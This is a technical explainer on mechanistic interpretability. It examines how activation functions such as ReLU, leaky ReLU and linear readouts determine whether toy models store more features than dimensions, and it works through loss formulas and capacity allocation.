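# How the choice of activation function shapes superposition in toy models

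## Superposition and the two places where a nonlinearity acts

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers, called its activation vector, whose length is the layer's dimension, or width. Between layers, the network applies an activation function, usually a simple one such as max(0, z) that acts on each number separately. Without activation functions, any stack of layers would be equivalent to a single linear map.

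Mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain trained networks through their internal parts, would be much easier if each neuron tracked one recognisable property of the input, but few neurons seem to. Lawrence Chan (2024), in *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity*, cites an attempt to label the 307,000 neurons of GPT-2, in which short explanations written by GPT-4 captured more than half of the variance for only 5,203. A poor explanation does not prove that a neuron tracks several properties, but closer studies of image and text models have repeatedly found neurons that do.

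A network in superposition represents more properties than it has dimensions, so the properties have to share dimensions. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) produced superposition in networks small enough to inspect completely. It appeared when they put a nonlinear activation function at the output, but not in an otherwise identical network without one. The choice of activation function therefore bears on how much a network shares its dimensions, and in what pattern.

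### Features, directions and interference

A feature is a property of the input that a model may represent, such as "mentions a dog". Nobody has a fully satisfactory definition, but Elhage and colleagues used a working definition of a feature as a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. Toy models don't need a general definition because the experimenter chooses the features, and each one is a coordinate xᵢ of a synthetic input x.

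Suppose a layer has m dimensions and there are n features. Each feature has a feature direction Wᵢ, a vector of length m, and the layer's activation vector is the sum of these directions, each scaled by the value of its feature:

h = x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + … + xₙWₙ = Wx

Here W is the matrix whose columns are the feature directions. To read feature i back, take the dot product of h with Wᵢ:

Wᵢ·h = ‖Wᵢ‖² xᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ (Wᵢ·Wⱼ) xⱼ

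The first term is the signal. The sum is interference, the false signal that other active features add to the readout of feature i because their directions overlap with Wᵢ. If all the directions are orthogonal, the interference is zero.

Two dimensions are enough to show the main cases. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) illustrates three of them. The horizontal and vertical axes represent two neurons.

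If feature 1 is at (1, 0) and feature 2 is at (0, 1), each neuron responds to only one feature. Such a neuron is called dedicated, or monosemantic.

If we next rotate both directions by 45°, to (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71), both neurons respond to both features. They are now shared neurons, which the literature calls polysemantic. The two directions are still perpendicular, so each readout is still exact and the rotation loses no information.

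Finally, five features can form a regular pentagon in the same plane, with neighbouring directions 72° apart. The dot product is 0.31 between neighbours and −0.81 between non-neighbours. When only feature 1 is active, with value 1, the readouts are 0.31 for its two neighbours and −0.81 for the other two features, although all four are absent. Rotating the pentagon doesn't remove these errors, because rotation leaves the angles unchanged.

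Only the pentagon is superposition. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) defines superposition formally by two conditions. Every feature in the set must overlap with at least one other, and a single decoder must recover each feature with a mean squared error of at most a fraction ε of that feature's variance. Shi and colleagues point out that a set with no more features than dimensions can also meet both conditions, so "superposition" here also requires more features than dimensions.

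Such an arrangement can be worthwhile when features are sparse. Let p be the activation probability, the chance that a feature is nonzero on a given input, and let the five features be independent. At p = 0.5, two or more features are active together on 81% of inputs, and their interference accumulates in the readouts of features that are present. At p = 0.05, this happens on about 2% of inputs. Most of the remaining interference comes from a single active feature affecting the readouts of absent ones, and a suitable activation function can remove part of it.

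Interference can sometimes help reconstruction. Prieto and colleagues trained small networks to compress and reconstruct lists of the words in Wikipedia passages, where features are strongly correlated. The directions for "December" and "Christmas" overlapped, and because the two words tend to occur together, the overlap helped the reconstruction. Toy experiments with independent features leave out this effect, so they understate how useful interference can be.

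### The privileged basis

In a layer of neurons, superposition forces some neurons to be shared between features, but neurons can also be shared without it, as with the rotated pair in the plane. Chan imagines a layer of width 10,000. If it represents only ten features, every neuron may look mixed, yet some linear transformation may separate the features cleanly. If it represents a million, no orthogonal transformation can separate them.

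Whether the neuron axes are meaningful depends on the architecture. If the network reads a hidden layer only through linear maps, we can multiply W by any rotation matrix O and rotate the readout to match without changing any output, since (OW)ᵀ(OW) = WᵀW. We therefore have no reason to expect features to lie along the axes. Elhage and colleagues give word embeddings and the residual stream of a transformer (the running vector that each part of the network reads from and adds to) as examples of such layers.

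Applying ReLU, the function max(0, z), to each hidden neuron breaks this symmetry. Features with nonnegative values pass through ReLU unchanged if they lie on the axes. Under the 45° rotation, however, the first neuron receives 0.71(x₁ − x₂) and the second receives 0.71(x₁ + x₂). When x₂ exceeds x₁, the first neuron outputs 0, so only the sum of the two features remains and no later layer can separate them. Aligning features with the axes avoids this loss of information, so training can favor that alignment. The axes now form a privileged basis, meaning a set of axes that the architecture makes special, usually because a nonlinearity acts on each axis separately.

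A privileged basis encourages features to align with neurons but doesn't guarantee that they will. Chan lists several reasons why they may not, even when there are fewer features than neurons. Training may stop at a good but imperfect solution that mixes unrelated features. One neuron may represent a weighted combination of two correlated features. Mixing may also be useful for the task. For example, a small ReLU network can multiply x by y well by approximating (x + y)²/4 and (x − y)²/4 and subtracting the second from the first. Its neurons then respond to both inputs, although the problem has only two dimensions and involves no superposition. Chan still expects superposition to cause a substantial share of the mixing in real networks, and says he has no concrete demonstration of the other causes in those networks.

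### The toy data

Most experiments on this subject use the synthetic data of Elhage and colleagues or a close variant. The data reflects the assumptions that real features are sparse, outnumber the neurons, and differ in importance. Each xᵢ is zero with probability 1 − p and is otherwise drawn uniformly from [0, 1]. All features normally have the same p, and they are independent unless an experiment deliberately correlates them. Elhage and colleagues write S for the probability of a zero, so their 1 − S is p. They call the uniform distribution an arbitrary choice and mention exponential and power-law distributions as natural alternatives.

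The model's output x′ should reproduce x, and training minimises a weighted squared error:

L = Σₓ Σᵢ Iᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

The outer sum runs over inputs. The weight Iᵢ is the importance of feature i, and it only multiplies that feature's error. In a typical small experiment, n = 20, m = 5 and Iᵢ = 0.7ⁱ, so an error on the last feature counts about a thousandth as much as the same error on the first.

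These choices determine the loss from leaving a feature out. If a model ignores feature i, its best option is to output the feature's average value, p/2, on every input, which gives an average loss of Iᵢ(p/3 − p²/4). Training balances this loss against the interference that storing the feature would cause.

### Storage and computation

In the storage model, the network has to compress n features into m dimensions and recover them:

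h = Wx
x′ = f(Wᵀh + b) = f(WᵀWx + b)

The model writes the features with a matrix W and reads them with its transpose. Elhage and colleagues tied the two together to make clear which direction belongs to which feature. The bias b has one entry per feature. For the activation function f, they compared the identity, f(z) = z, with ReLU.

For a single feature, the function f receives the signal, the interference and the bias already added up:

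x′ᵢ = f(‖Wᵢ‖² xᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ (Wᵢ·Wⱼ) xⱼ + bᵢ)

Its only job is to let the signal through and suppress the rest. In the storage model, f is a filter.

The m hidden dimensions have no nonlinearity of their own, and the output depends on W only through WᵀW, so the storage model's hidden layer has no privileged basis, whatever f is. It therefore makes little sense to ask which hidden neuron represents which feature. A feature can still have a dimension to itself if its direction is orthogonal to all the others, in which case its capacity, the fraction of a dimension it receives, is 1. Lad and Kostolansky (2023), in *The Effect of Activation Functions On Superposition in Toy Models*, trained storage models with six different functions as f. They describe superposition as one neuron learning several features, and they plot how each hidden dimension divides among the features. Rotating the hidden space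 would change those plots but leave every output the same, so the WᵀW matrices they also show are better evidence.

In the computation model, the hidden neurons have to produce something new:

y = W_out f(W_in x)

The target is a nonlinear function of the features, and f acts on each hidden neuron, so the hidden layer has a privileged basis and a feature can literally have a dedicated neuron. The standard example, again from Elhage and colleagues, is computing the absolute value of every feature. Nonzero feature values come from [−1, 1] for this task, because the absolute value of a non-negative input is just the input. Two ReLU neurons can compute the absolute value of one feature, because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The experiment tests whether a network with fewer than two neurons per feature can still compute the absolute values by sharing neurons between features.

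Changing the activation function therefore has different effects in the two models. If the identity function replaces ReLU, the storage model can still do its task, although it can store fewer features. The computation model can't, because its output becomes a linear function of x. For values spread symmetrically around zero, x and |x| are uncorrelated, so the best linear prediction of |x| is a constant. Replacing ReLU with tanh changes how the filter in the storage model treats signal and interference. In the computation model as written above, with no bias on the hidden neurons, tanh makes it impossible to compute the absolute value with any number of neurons, because tanh(−z) = −tanh(z), so flipping the sign of x flips the sign of y.

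Some experiments use both kinds of nonlinearity. The absolute-value network of Elhage and colleagues, h = ReLU(W₁x) and y′ = ReLU(W₂h + b), uses the first ReLU to compute and the second, at the output, to filter. Replacing both at once makes it impossible to tell which change caused the result.

A hidden activation function shows its effect only when the task needs it, so moving the nonlinearity into the hidden layer is not enough to make a model of computation. Elhage and colleagues also trained a network with a hidden ReLU simply to copy its input, and it learned to avoid the ReLU's nonlinearity. When the hidden layer had a bias, training made all the biases positive, which kept the neurons in the range where ReLU is linear. Without a bias but with enough features, the network approximated one by averaging over many features. They consider this a significant weakness of the model.

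Neither model is a small-scale version of a language model. A transformer applies its activation function to the hidden neurons of its MLP layers (multilayer perceptrons, the blocks between the attention layers), which is where the computation model applies f. The storage model applies its function at the output, which Elhage and colleagues justify on the grounds that an activation function follows the readout when a network uses a stored feature. A hidden neuron in a transformer plausibly both filters what it reads from a vector storing many features in superposition and computes something with it. A result from one toy model alone is therefore weak evidence for a claim about transformers.

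### The elementwise activation functions

The table lists the seven functions that come up most often. The last three columns show each function's output, with no bias, for the pentagon's three readouts when one feature is active with value 1. These readouts are −0.81 for a non-neighbour, 0.31 for a neighbour, and 1 for the active feature. A perfect filter would return 0, 0 and 1.

| Function | f(z) | Description | f(−0.81) | f(0.31) | f(1) |
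|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | z | Changes nothing | −0.81 | 0.31 | 1 |
| ReLU | max(0, z) | Sets negative values to zero | 0 | 0.31 | 1 |
| Leaky ReLU | z if z > 0, otherwise az (here a = 0.1) | Shrinks negative values without removing them | −0.08 | 0.31 | 1 |
| GELU | z·Φ(z), with Φ the cumulative normal distribution | Smoothed ReLU with a shallow dip below zero | −0.17 | 0.19 | 0.84 |
| SiLU | z / (1 + e⁻ᶻ) | Smoothed ReLU with a somewhat deeper dip | −0.25 | 0.18 | 0.73 |
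| Sigmoid | 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ) | S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, equal to 0.5 at z = 0 | 0.31 | 0.58 | 0.73 |
| Tanh | (eᶻ − e⁻ᶻ) / (eᶻ + e⁻ᶻ) | S-shaped curve from −1 to 1, equal to 0 at z = 0 | −0.67 | 0.30 | 0.76 |

No function in the table filters these raw values perfectly. Training adjusts the lengths of the feature directions and the biases, so the columns show each function's starting point and can't be used to rank trained models. For example, a sigmoid readout needs a strongly negative bias to output a value near zero for an absent feature.

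Leaky ReLU is ReLU when a = 0 and linear when a = 1, so experimenters can vary a to study the range between them. In the online essay *Controlling Superposition*, Thomas Walker did this in a small storage model and found that superposition faded gradually as a increased.

All seven functions act on each number separately. Softmax-style functions such as SoLU (the softmax linear unit) make each neuron's output depend on every other neuron in the layer. Bilinear layers have no activation function and instead multiply two linear maps of the input.

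## Why a ReLU readout allows superposition and a linear one does not

With a linear readout, all the interference in the storage model reaches the output, and training can limit it only by choosing better feature directions. A ReLU removes part of the interference before it reaches the output. Writing out the loss for each case shows how much this matters.

### The linear loss

Suppose the features are independent, with average zero and the same variance v. The linear model's average loss is then

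L = v [ Σᵢ Iᵢ(1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ(Wᵢ·Wⱼ)² ]

Elhage and colleagues adapted this formula from work by Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli on linear networks. The first sum, which they call feature benefit, is zero when every direction has length 1, and each feature the model leaves out adds its full importance Iᵢ. The second sum, interference, adds up how strongly each feature i leaks into the readout of each other feature j, weighted by the importance of j.

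The toy features average p/2 rather than zero, but the bias of a linear model can correct for this exactly. The formula still holds, with v = p/3 − p²/4, which is the loss from ignoring a feature of importance 1. The activation probability p appears only in v, which multiplies the bracket. Making the features sparser therefore rescales the loss without changing which W is best, so sparsity doesn't lead a linear model to share dimensions.

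The bracket is the squared distance between WᵀW and the identity matrix, with each row weighted by importance. The identity has rank n, while WᵀW has rank at most m. By the Eckart–Young theorem, the best rank-m approximation keeps only the m largest entries. The lowest possible loss is therefore v times the total importance of the n − m least important features. If all the importances differ, only one matrix WᵀW achieves this loss, with ones on the diagonal for the m most important features and zeros everywhere else.

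When features are equally important, a linear model can share dimensions between them without increasing its loss, but it gains nothing by doing so. For two features in one dimension, W = [0.71, −0.71] gives a benefit term of 2 × (1 − 0.5)² = 0.5 and an interference term of 2 × 0.5² = 0.5, for a total loss of v. Dedicating the dimension to one feature also loses v. Lengthening the directions to W = [1, −1] restores the full signal but raises the interference to 2, so the loss doubles. With a linear readout, the pentagon of five unit-length directions loses 7.5v, compared with 5v for ignoring all five features and 3v for the best linear model.

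Using separate matrices for writing and reading doesn't help either. Shi and colleagues show that no pair of linear maps can bring the loss below v(n − m) when features are equally important and uncorrelated. The layer width needed for a linear readout to work on sparse inputs is a separate question, and it depends on the error allowed.

This bound need not hold for correlated features. If exactly one of three colours is present on every input, two numbers determine all three features. More generally, Prieto and colleagues point out that if the covariance matrix of the features has rank at most m, a linear model can reconstruct all n of them from overlapping directions. They call this linear superposition. In one of their experiments, 12 features had correlations that followed a circle, and a linear model arranged their directions to match. A ReLU model did the same when it had fewer than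 six dimensions, but with six to ten it stored the features in antipodal pairs. The claim that a linear readout gains nothing from superposition therefore assumes that the features are independent.

### The ReLU loss with one active feature

With a ReLU at the output, the loss depends on which features are active together. Elhage and colleagues therefore group the inputs by their number of active features:

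L = (1−p)ⁿL₀ + p(1−p)ⁿ⁻¹L₁ + p²(1−p)ⁿ⁻²L₂ + …

Here L₀ is the loss on the empty input, L₁ adds up the losses on inputs with one active feature, and so on. When p is small, the first two terms dominate. L₀ is just a penalty on positive biases, because a positive bias produces an output when no feature is present. If the active feature has value 1, L₁ becomes

Σᵢ Iᵢ(1 − ReLU(‖Wᵢ‖² + bᵢ))² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ ReLU(Wᵢ·Wⱼ + bⱼ)²

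These terms are again benefit and interference, but the interference now passes through the ReLU before the loss squares it. Suppose bⱼ = 0 and the two directions point away from each other, so that Wᵢ·Wⱼ is negative. The ReLU then outputs zero, which is the correct value for an absent feature, so the interference adds nothing to the loss. In the linear model, an overlap of −0.81 adds as much to the loss as one of +0.81.

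In the pentagon, one active feature causes a total squared error of 1.5 across the other four readouts if the model is linear. A ReLU sets the two negative readouts to zero, which leaves the two readouts of 0.31 and reduces the error to 0.19.

A negative bias can remove the rest of the interference. If every bias is −0.31, the neighbours' readouts fall to zero as well, but the active feature's readout also drops from 1 to 0.69. The model can compensate by making all the directions about 20% longer and the biases about −0.45, so that a feature with value 1 comes out as 1. But a feature with value 0.65 then comes out as 0.49, and anything below 0.31 disappears. Training has to balance this distortion against the interference that the bias removes.

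Negative interference causes no error only when it falls on an absent feature. If that feature is also active, the interference reduces its positive readout, and the ReLU passes on the reduced value. These errors appear in L₂ and the later terms, which is why superposition in a ReLU model depends on sparsity.

### Two features in one dimension

The smallest case that shows the trade-off has two equally important features sharing one dimension, with W = [1, −1] and no bias. The hidden value is h = x₁ − x₂, and the outputs are ReLU(h) for the first feature and ReLU(−h) for the second.

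If only one feature is active, both outputs are exactly right. For example, if x₁ = 0.6 and x₂ = 0, h = 0.6 and the outputs are 0.6 and 0. Errors occur only when both features are active. If x₁ = 0.6 and x₂ = 0.2, the outputs are 0.4 and 0, so each is too low by 0.2, the smaller of the two values. The square of the smaller of two uniform values averages 1/6. Both outputs have this squared error, and both features are active with probability p², so the average loss is p²/3.

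The alternative is to dedicate the dimension to one feature and output the average value of the other, which loses p/3 − p²/4. Sharing is better when

p²/3 < p/3 − p²/4, or p < 4/7.

| p | Antipodal pair, ReLU readout | One dedicated feature (also the best linear result) | Antipodal pair W = [1, −1], linear readout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.333 | 0.083 | 0.167 |
| 0.5 | 0.083 | 0.104 | 0.208 |
| 0.1 | 0.003 | 0.031 | 0.062 |
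| 0.01 | 0.00003 | 0.003 | 0.007 |

At p = 0.1, the ReLU pair's loss is about a ninth of the loss from dedicating the dimension to one feature. A linear readout can't get its loss below 0.031 at that sparsity, whatever directions and biases it uses. The ReLU pair's advantage grows as p falls, because its loss is proportional to p² while the loss from ignoring a feature is roughly proportional to p.

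Shi and colleagues work through a similar example in which each feature is either on, with probability p, or off. The best linear readout of h = x₁ − x₂ explains exactly half of each feature's variance, however sparse the features are. The ReLU readout explains a fraction 1 − p/(1 − p), or about 89% at p = 0.1. Someone who uses a linear probe (a linear map trained to read a property from a layer) to check whether a network represents a feature may therefore get a poor score for a feature that the network can recover with a ReLU.

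The example also depends on the features never being negative. The online teaching notebook *Even Smaller Models of Superposition* lists positivity as one of three ingredients, along with sparsity and the nonlinearity. If x₁ were −0.5, the hidden value would be −0.5, and the model would output 0.5 for the second feature, as if that feature were present.

Features that take both signs need a different nonlinearity. Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner (2026), in *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders*, studied features distributed symmetrically around zero, with an odd power such as f(z) = z³ as the readout. Cubing leaves a readout of 1 unchanged but shrinks one of 0.3 to 0.027, so it suppresses small interference of either sign. With a linear readout, the largest possible reduction in loss, relative to a model that always outputs zero, is proportional to pm, the same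 order as with dedicated dimensions. With zᵏ it grows as pmᵏ, provided there are more than mᵏ features and p is below about m⁻ᵏ. For k = 3 and m = 10, that is a hundredfold difference, apart from constant factors the proof leaves open. Their simulations with 6,000 features agreed with the proof at small p, but at larger p the upper and lower bounds no longer match, and the simulations didn't settle the question.

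Readouts other than a ReLU can also make superposition worthwhile, but they must suppress interference more than they suppress the signal. Whether a readout can do this depends on the values the features take.

### What trained models do

The calculations compare hand-chosen solutions, so they don't show which one training will find. Elhage and colleagues trained linear and ReLU models with n = 20 features, m = 5 dimensions and importances of 0.7ⁱ. They judged whether a model represented feature i by the length of Wᵢ, which is close to 1 for a represented feature and 0 for an ignored one. To measure how much feature i shared its direction with other features, they projected every other feature's direction onto Wᵢ and summed the squared projections.

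The linear model kept only the five most important features, as did the ReLU model when every feature was always active. As the features became sparser, the ReLU model began to store additional ones, starting with the less important features, which it placed in antipodal pairs. The most important features kept their own dimensions until sparsity was higher. At high sparsity every feature was in superposition, and some positive interference had begun to appear, with negative biases helping to offset it. A larger model, with 80 features in 20 dimensions and importances of 0.9ⁱ, showed essentially the same pattern.

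To isolate what happens to a single feature, "Toy Models of Superposition" trains models with two features and one hidden dimension. It fixes the first feature's importance at 1, varies the second's from 0.1 to 10, and varies the activation probability of both from 1 to 0.01. At each setting, it trains ten models, discards the one with the highest loss, and averages the other nine. The resulting phase diagram has three regions: the model ignores the second feature, shares the dimension between the two, or dedicates the dimension to the second and ignores the first.

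The two-feature calculation reproduces this layout. An antipodal pair costs each feature p²/6 times its importance. Let r be the importance of the second feature, with r no greater than 1. Sharing then beats ignoring the second feature when

p < 2r/(1 + 2.5r)

At r = 1 this gives the earlier threshold of 4/7. At r = 0.5 the features must be sparser, with p below 0.44, and at r = 0.1 the threshold is 0.16. When the second feature is more important, the roles reverse, so the threshold at r = 10 is again 0.16. This also suggests why less important features enter superposition first in the larger model. Interference with an important feature increases the loss more, so a minor feature can share a dimension with another minor feature at a smaller increase in loss than with an important one.

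Elhage and colleagues compared the losses of three solutions, W = [1, 0], [0, 1] and [1, −1], and found a first-order phase change. At a phase boundary, the losses of two solutions cross, so the best weights jump from one to the other.

Training can find solutions outside this list. In a comment published with the paper, Tom McGrath of DeepMind solved the loss exactly for two features in one dimension without biases. When both features are important and usually active, the best weights are close to [0.71, 0.71]. The model then outputs the average of the two features in place of each, which McGrath calls the "confused feature" regime. The directions overlap completely, but neither feature can be recovered accurately, so this isn't superposition.

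The missing bias helps to explain this result. Averaging two equally important features gives a loss of p/3 − p²/4. Ignoring one of them gives the same loss if a bias can supply its average value, but p/3 if there is no bias. Averaging is therefore better in McGrath's model, while the two tie in a model with biases. McGrath also found settings where the loss has two minima and the better one is reached from fewer starting points. Training may then settle on the worse solution, so a phase diagram of trained models needn't show the optimum everywhere.

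In another comment, Kshitij Sachan of Redwood Research reported that the phase diagrams looked quite different with other activation functions, and that some seemed to produce more sharing than others.

A much larger experiment supports the contrast between the loss from sharing dimensions and the loss from ignoring features. Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent phases of superposition*, trained ReLU storage models with 10,000 equally important features, of which 50 were active on an average input. At every width they tested, the effective number of represented features exceeded the number of dimensions. In narrow models, though, the features split into two groups despite being statistically identical. Feature vectors in one group had lengths of order 1, while those in the other were close to zero. As the width increased, more features joined the first group until the model represented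 all of them.

Guo and colleagues explain the split with the same comparison as in the two-feature case. Ignoring a feature adds a loss proportional to p, whatever the model's width. Representing every feature adds a loss of roughly p²(n/m)·log(1/p) per feature, which falls as the model gets wider. The two losses are comparable when m is about E·log(n/E), where E is the average number of active features. In their main experiment, this width is about 265, times a constant of order 1. A ReLU therefore makes superposition possible, but not necessarily worthwhile for every feature.

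### Between ReLU and linear

The antipodal pair can also be used to predict the effect of a leaky ReLU readout as its slope a for negative inputs rises from 0 (ReLU) to 1 (linear). When one feature with value x is active, the absent feature's readout is −ax instead of zero. The model can reduce this error by shortening both directions, but this also weakens the active feature's readout. If the features are equally important and very sparse, the best compromise is ‖W‖² = 1/(1 + a²), which gives a loss 2a²/(1 + a²) times the loss from dedicating the dimension to one feature. This ratio is 0.02 at a = 0.1, 0.4 at a = 0.5, 0.9 at a = 0.9, and 1 at a = 1, where sharing the dimension no longer has any advantage.

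The gradual decline that Thomas Walker observed in *Controlling Superposition* fits this calculation. Walker also trained models on inputs that each combined one of three colours with one of two shapes. With two hidden dimensions, the training loss rose as the readout became more linear, but with three it hardly depended on the slope. The correlations in the data offer a simpler explanation than Walker's, which was that two dimensions are unusually restrictive for five features. Two numbers determine the colour and one determines the shape, so a linear model with three dimensions can already reconstruct all five features exactly.

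Walker then applied the same idea to trained networks. InceptionV1 is an image classifier made of blocks of ReLU neurons. Walker replaced the ReLUs in one block at a time with leaky ReLUs, without retraining, and measured accuracy on part of the ImageNet dataset. Accuracy fell most for blocks 3a and 4e and least for the last block, 5b. Walker expected blocks that rely heavily on superposition to be the most sensitive. Block 3a has the fewest neurons, and other researchers had found neurons in 4e that respond to unrelated things. Block 5b has 1,024 neurons, more than the 1,000 image classes, so its features may not have to share neurons.

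Increasing the slope in block 4e also concentrated the network's predictions in a few classes. In a sample of 4,096 images, it predicted "buckle" 1,093 times and "mask" 326 times. One neuron in that block was already known to respond to several things. Changing its activation shifted the network's confidence in various classes more than the same change to a random neuron in block 3a did.

The other tests used MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. Walker trained autoencoders to compress and reconstruct the images, using a leaky ReLU at a bottleneck of 8, 16, 32 or 64 dimensions, and then changed the slope of the leaky ReLU after training. This could sharply increase the reconstruction error, though less so in the larger models. A digit classifier with 16 hidden neurons was much less sensitive to the change, while one with 8 was more sensitive. Walker concluded that the autoencoders relied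 on superposition more than the classifiers did, and suggested that such changes could be used to estimate the amount of superposition in a trained network.

Damage from replacing ReLU with a linear activation is weak evidence that a network used superposition, because the network can depend on the nonlinearity for other reasons. For example, two ReLU neurons can compute |x| for a single feature as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). If we make both neurons linear, the output is x − x = 0 for every input. The swap destroys the computation even though there was no superposition.

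Walker's own experiments suggest the same problem. In one task, a network with three inputs and eight hidden neurons had to distinguish a sphere from a hollow shell around it. Performance transferred poorly between slopes, which Walker attributed to the nonlinearity doing something more complex than recovering features. The network had more hidden neurons than inputs, so a shortage of dimensions does not obviously explain the poor transfer.

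When Walker trained the autoencoders with a given slope from the start, they reached similar errors at every slope, including a = 1. The large errors appeared when the slope changed after training. A swap therefore measures how closely the weights have adapted to one function, not whether the task needed that function. In InceptionV1, a swap also gives the later blocks negative values that were absent in training, and the number of later blocks depends on the position of the swap. This may partly explain the differences between blocks.

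The toy model provides better evidence because we can train it separately at each slope and inspect WᵀW directly. In a trained language or image model, we would first have to identify the feature directions.

### The loss matters too

A linear readout does not allow superposition when features are independent, because squared error penalizes every false signal on an absent feature. This argument does not hold if the loss ignores absent features.

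Suppose each training input has one target feature t, and the loss is only that feature's squared error, (xₜ − x′ₜ)². If no other feature is active, a linear model achieves zero loss whenever every feature's direction has length 1. This holds for any number of features and any angles between their directions. The model could even give every feature the same direction, so low loss alone doesn't show that the features have different directions.

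The task becomes harder when other features are sometimes active, because they disturb the readout of the target. An informal experiment tested this case with 100 features, two hidden dimensions and no activation function. The target varied between 0 and 1, and the other active features between 0 and 0.1. The trained model gave all 100 features directions spread around the plane. When the experimenters activated one feature at a time, the correct output was the largest for 31 of the 100. With sparser training inputs, this number rose above 50.

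These models don't reconstruct their inputs. With so many directions in a plane, neighbours lie close together, so one active feature produces strong readouts for many absent ones. The model can tolerate this because the loss selects the right output, which a ReLU and a negative bias would otherwise have to do. Critics of the experiment objected that this makes the task unrealistically easy, since a real network must usually read its features without information about which ones are present.

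Some tasks don't require absent features to read zero. If a later step only picks the largest readout, n directions of equal length spaced evenly around a circle are enough to identify any single active feature, because each direction overlaps most with itself. The readout is still linear, but picking the largest value is a nonlinear operation that happens outside the model.

How the loss weighs errors may also matter in networks that compute with their features, since *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (2026) reports superposition in a network trained on the fourth power of the error. An experiment that compares activation functions therefore has to keep the loss fixed, and its results may not hold for a different loss.

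## Dividing capacity between dedicated and shared dimensions

The calculations for the antipodal pair compare a few arrangements of two features, but with more features and dimensions there are soon too many arrangements to check. *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues, 2022) instead treats the choice as an allocation problem. A layer with m dimensions has m units of capacity to divide among its features, and the best division gives capacity to the features where it reduces the loss most. The paper solves this problem exactly for a network with a quadratic activation function and compares the result with trained networks that used ReLU and GELU.

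### Measuring a fraction of a dimension

The capacity of feature i compares the overlap of its direction with itself to its overlap with all directions, its own included:

Cᵢ = (Wᵢ·Wᵢ)² / Σⱼ (Wᵢ·Wⱼ)²

A feature whose direction is orthogonal to all the others has capacity 1. In an antipodal pair of equal lengths, each feature has capacity 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2. In the pentagon, each has 1/(1 + 2 × 0.31² + 2 × 0.81²) = 0.4. A feature whose direction has length zero has capacity 0 by convention. Shi and colleagues point out that the formula is algebraically the same as the "feature dimensionality" of Elhage and colleagues.

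If the features are uncorrelated and have equal variance, the capacity Cᵢ is also the squared correlation between xᵢ and its linear readout Wᵢ·h. This agrees with the earlier result for the antipodal pair, where each feature has a capacity of 1/2 and a linear readout explains half of its variance.

The capacities of all features add up to at most m. Let gᵢ be column i of the matrix WᵀW, so that Cᵢ is the squared i-th entry of gᵢ divided by ‖gᵢ‖². Let P be the projection onto the span of these columns, and let eᵢ be the vector with a one in position i and zeros elsewhere. Since gᵢ lies in that span, its i-th entry is gᵢ·eᵢ = gᵢ·Peᵢ, which is at most ‖gᵢ‖‖Peᵢ‖ by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. So Cᵢ ≤ ‖Peᵢ‖². Summed over all features, ‖Peᵢ‖² equals the dimension of the span, which is at most m.

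Some of a layer's capacity can also go unused. Two unit-length directions 45° apart in a plane each have capacity 1/(1 + 0.5) = 0.67, so together they use only 1.33 of the plane's total capacity of 2. Making them perpendicular would give each a capacity of 1.

### The allocation rule

Let L(C₁, …, Cₙ) be the lowest loss the network can reach when each feature i has capacity Cᵢ. The marginal value of capacity for feature i is −∂L/∂Cᵢ, the rate at which the loss falls as Cᵢ increases.

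If two features have capacities strictly between 0 and 1 and marginal values of 5 and 3, moving 0.01 units of capacity from the second to the first changes the loss by about 0.01 × (3 − 5) = −0.02, so the original division wasn't optimal. At an optimum no such transfer can help, so all features with fractional capacity must have the same marginal value, λ. A feature can have capacity 0 only if its marginal value there is at most λ, and capacity 1 only if its marginal value there is at least λ.

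Scherlis and colleagues derive this rule by minimising L + λ(ΣCᵢ − m) with every capacity Cᵢ between 0 and 1. Under the rule, a feature's capacity stays at either limit over a range of importances, which explains why so many features in toy models end up with a capacity of exactly 0 or 1.

Equal marginal values don't by themselves make sharing the best choice. It also matters how the marginal value changes as a feature receives more capacity. Consider two features competing for one dimension, where each feature's loss depends only on its own capacity:

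- If the loss is (1 − C)², returns diminish. An equal split costs 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5, while dedicating the dimension to one feature costs 0 + 1 = 1.
- If the loss is 1 − C², returns increase. An equal split costs 0.75 + 0.75 = 1.5, while dedicating the dimension still costs 1.

With increasing returns, an equal split is unstable. After a small transfer, the feature that gained capacity has the higher marginal value, so transferring more to it reduces the loss further. This continues until one feature has no capacity or the other has a full dimension. Because the total capacity m is a whole number, no feature is left with a fraction of a dimension.

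The linear readout falls exactly between these two cases. If a layer wastes no capacity, the best linear readout of feature i has a loss proportional to Iᵢ(1 − Cᵢ), where Iᵢ is the feature's importance. Each unit of capacity given to that feature then reduces the loss by the same amount, which is why sharing dimensions did not help the linear model.

### A network that computes squares

To find out when returns diminish, we need a model whose loss we can write in terms of capacity. Scherlis and colleagues chose a computation model with a single output. The target is a weighted sum of squares,

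y = Σᵢ vᵢxᵢ²

where vᵢ is the importance of feature i. The network has m hidden neurons, fewer than the number of features. Each neuron squares its input, and the output adds up the results and a bias:

ỹ = ‖Wx‖² + b = Σᵢ ‖Wᵢ‖²xᵢ² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ (Wᵢ·Wⱼ)xᵢxⱼ + b

The network could reproduce the target exactly if it had one neuron per feature. With fewer neurons, some features have to share a neuron or be left out. For instance, a neuron that adds two features and squares the sum outputs x₁² + x₂² + 2x₁x₂. The first two terms match the target, and the third is an error that is zero unless both features are active.

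The features are independent, with mean 0, variance 1 and the same kurtosis, k = E[xᵢ⁴]. The best bias cancels the average error. What remains of ỹ − y is

Σᵢ (‖Wᵢ‖² − vᵢ)(xᵢ² − 1) + Σᵢ≠ⱼ (Wᵢ·Wⱼ)xᵢxⱼ

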